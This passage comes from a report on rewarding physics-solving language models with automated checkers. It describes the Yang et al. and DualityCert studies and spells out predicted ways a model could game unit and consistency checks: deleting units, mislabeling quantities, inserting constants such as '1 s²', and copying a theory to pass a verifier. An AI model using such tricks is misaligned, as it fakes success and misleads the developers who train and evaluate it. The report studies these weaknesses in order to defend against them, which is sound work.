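where A is the correctness of the final answer. For M, the model first writes down the objects, assumptions and laws in the problem, and software compares them with a reference. For S, the model writes its solution as a simplified program, a second model translates that into Python, and a checker runs a set of tests on it. S is the share of the tests that the program passes.

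The checkers draw on a library of 147 physical laws. They test whether the numbers obey relations such as conservation of energy, whether intermediate results agree with each other, and whether the output changes correctly when an input changes. Yang and colleagues mention dimensional homogeneity as easy to check, but the tests they describe compare numbers and make almost no use of units.

In one of their examples, a charged ball enters a quarter-circle track of radius R at speed √(gR), is pushed along by an electric field, and should leave at √(3gR). One attempt left out the work done by the horizontal part of the electric force and gave an exit speed of √(gR). Both formulas have units of speed, so both pass a dimensional check. They also pass a test that increases R by 10%, since both speeds rise by about 5%. The energy test catches the mistake, because the ball should gain kinetic energy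 of mgR and this attempt gives it none.

On PhysReason, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 30.0% before training, 32.8% after training on final answers alone, and 47.9% with the full reward. Three runs with different seeds scored between 47.3% and 49.1%. Dropping M lowered the score to 45.3%, and dropping S lowered it to 44.0%. Part of the gain came from an earlier stage of supervised training on rewritten solutions, since the score was 37.3% without that stage.

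The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. Adding the tests to the answer reward also cut the share of such groups from 29.9% to 9.3%.

These results differ from those of Physics-R1, where partial credit lowered most scores, probably because the partial credit Yang and colleagues give is much harder to earn without doing the physics. Setting up the energy balance for a particular track takes more understanding than writing "kg" after a number. Their reward even allows a wrong answer to outscore a right one, because a good setup and passed tests can be worth 0.8 and the answer only 0.2. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

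The checkers completely rejected 4.9% of correct solutions that ran successfully. Their false-positive rate was 15.8%, mostly because of errors they didn't cover, such as a wrong final simplification. They cost about half a cent per problem to generate, but each one is based on a reference solution, which a dimensional check doesn't need.

### How a model can game a unit check

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task, and a model can do it without planning to. If an attempt happens to pass a check because of a careless unit label, it gets a higher reward than attempts that fail, and training makes that kind of label more common. The following tricks are predictions based on how unit checks work, and the training studies above don't document models learning them.

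The simplest way for a model to game a dimensional check is to leave out units. Some checkers, such as aquakin, skip quantities without units, so a model trained against one could remove a mismatch by deleting a unit. The dimensional part of Physics-R1's reward required at least one unit, but one safe unit was enough. The reward used by Yang and colleagues has a similar weakness. If the translator can't turn a solution into code, the reward omits S and gives the other two parts more weight, so that solution can earn more than one that translates but fails its tests. Yang and colleagues report that translation failures were rare.

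A model can also pass a unit check by mislabeling a quantity with convenient units. For example, if it writes a speed of 90 km/h as 90 m/s, a distance calculated from that speed will pass the check but be 3.6 times too large.

The third trick is to insert a constant with whatever dimension the formula needs, as Bridgman did with the tide formula. A model can get the inverted pendulum formula past the check by writing

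T = 2π√(g/L) × 1 s².

This passes a dimensional check and a unit check, even though the periods it gives are as wrong as before. It also passes a rescaling test if the program converts the constant along with everything else.

A model could even do well under a unit reward without any false labels, by giving formulas that are sure to pass. For a pendulum's period, √(L/g) would pass even though it lacks the factor of 2π. The earlier table of mistakes for a sinking grain contains several other formulas that would pass.

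How much these tricks raise a model's reward depends on how the reward is set. If the reward depends on exact correctness and the check is only a gate, the tricks don't help, because the answer is still wrong. If passing the check adds a bonus, they all raise the reward. If the reward depends on fit and the check is a gate, giving units to a constant helps most. A model can write the 2.007 in 2.007√L as 2.007 seconds per square root of a metre, and the formula then passes the gate and gets full marks for fit.

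### Agents facing a consistency verifier

*DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) uses a problem from theoretical physics to study how AI agents behave when they have to satisfy a verifier that can only find inconsistencies. Physicists sometimes conjecture that two theories describe the same behaviour at low energies. They often can't prove this, so they calculate certain quantities in both theories and check that they agree. A claim that passes gets a certificate, which, like passing a dimensional check, means only that no inconsistency was found.

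Yu started with pairs of theories that passed and made one change to the second theory in each pair, such as deleting a term or flipping a sign. This produced 145 broken claims. An agent received both theories and had to return a repaired version of the second. Yu used existing models without training them, and settled on the analysis before the main experiment.

An agent could pass the verifier by returning a copy of the first theory, because a theory always agrees with itself. Answering "T = T" would pass a unit check in the same way. Yu rejected exact copies, although a rule like that may not stop a copy with small changes. The agents also learned only which conditions had failed, not by how much, so they couldn't simply adjust numbers until the difference disappeared. For 111 of the 145 claims, the final check was stricter than the one the agents had been working with.

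Giving agents up to five tries instead of one, and telling them only that the last try had failed, raised the success rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 for Qwen-Plus. Naming the failed conditions added another 8.7 points for Qwen-Plus but made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-Chat. Yu then replaced the names with neutral placeholders to test whether the names themselves mattered, and Qwen-Plus's success rate was 6.4 points lower.

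The best way to use a fixed number of tries also depended on the model. With eleven tries, DeepSeek-Chat did 10.3 points better when each try started from scratch. Qwen-Plus did 14.7 points better with a single try followed by rounds of feedback.

This study defines success as passing the final check, so the gains could include exploits of undiscovered loopholes as well as correct repairs. That is acceptable in an experiment about how agents use a verifier, but it would be a problem in training, where the same score would determine what the model learns.

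### Limiting the damage

The most direct protection is to have a person or a separate program label the units of the quantities in the problem, and to prevent the model from changing those labels. The checker treats every other number as dimensionless unless it appears on an approved list of constants, such as the speed of light. It counts a missing unit as a failure instead of skipping it.

This works well in the pendulum problem. The constant of 1 s² isn't on the list, so the model can no longer use it to fix the units of the inverted formula. With only L and g available, Buckingham's theorem implies that every formula that passes has the form C√(L/g), so only the constant C can be wrong. The protection is weaker with more variables. In the drag problem, the check would still accept any function of the Reynolds number.

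With fixed labels, someone has to label each problem, and the checker will reject correct formulas that contain unlisted constants, such as the formula for a patient's body surface area. If the check is used as a gate, each false alarm means a correct answer goes unrewarded. Developers can find many of these false alarms before training by running the reference solutions through the checker.

A second protection is to keep a separate test of correctness that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose that during training the share of answers that pass the unit check rises from 80% to 99%, while accuracy on problems with known answers stays at 60%. The model has learned to satisfy the check without solving more problems. The test needs problems with reliable answers, but it can use far fewer problems than training does. The stricter final check in Yu's study had a similar purpose, though it still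 tested consistency rather than correctness.

If every training problem has a reliable answer, developers can reward exact correctness, and a unit check adds nothing. They have most reason to include a unit check when answers are missing, but the reward is then least able to distinguish a correct formula from a wrong one with the same dimensions. In that situation, it is safer to require a formula to pass the check before rewarding it for other evidence, such as fit to measurements or agreement with a conservation law, than to give points for passing the check itself.
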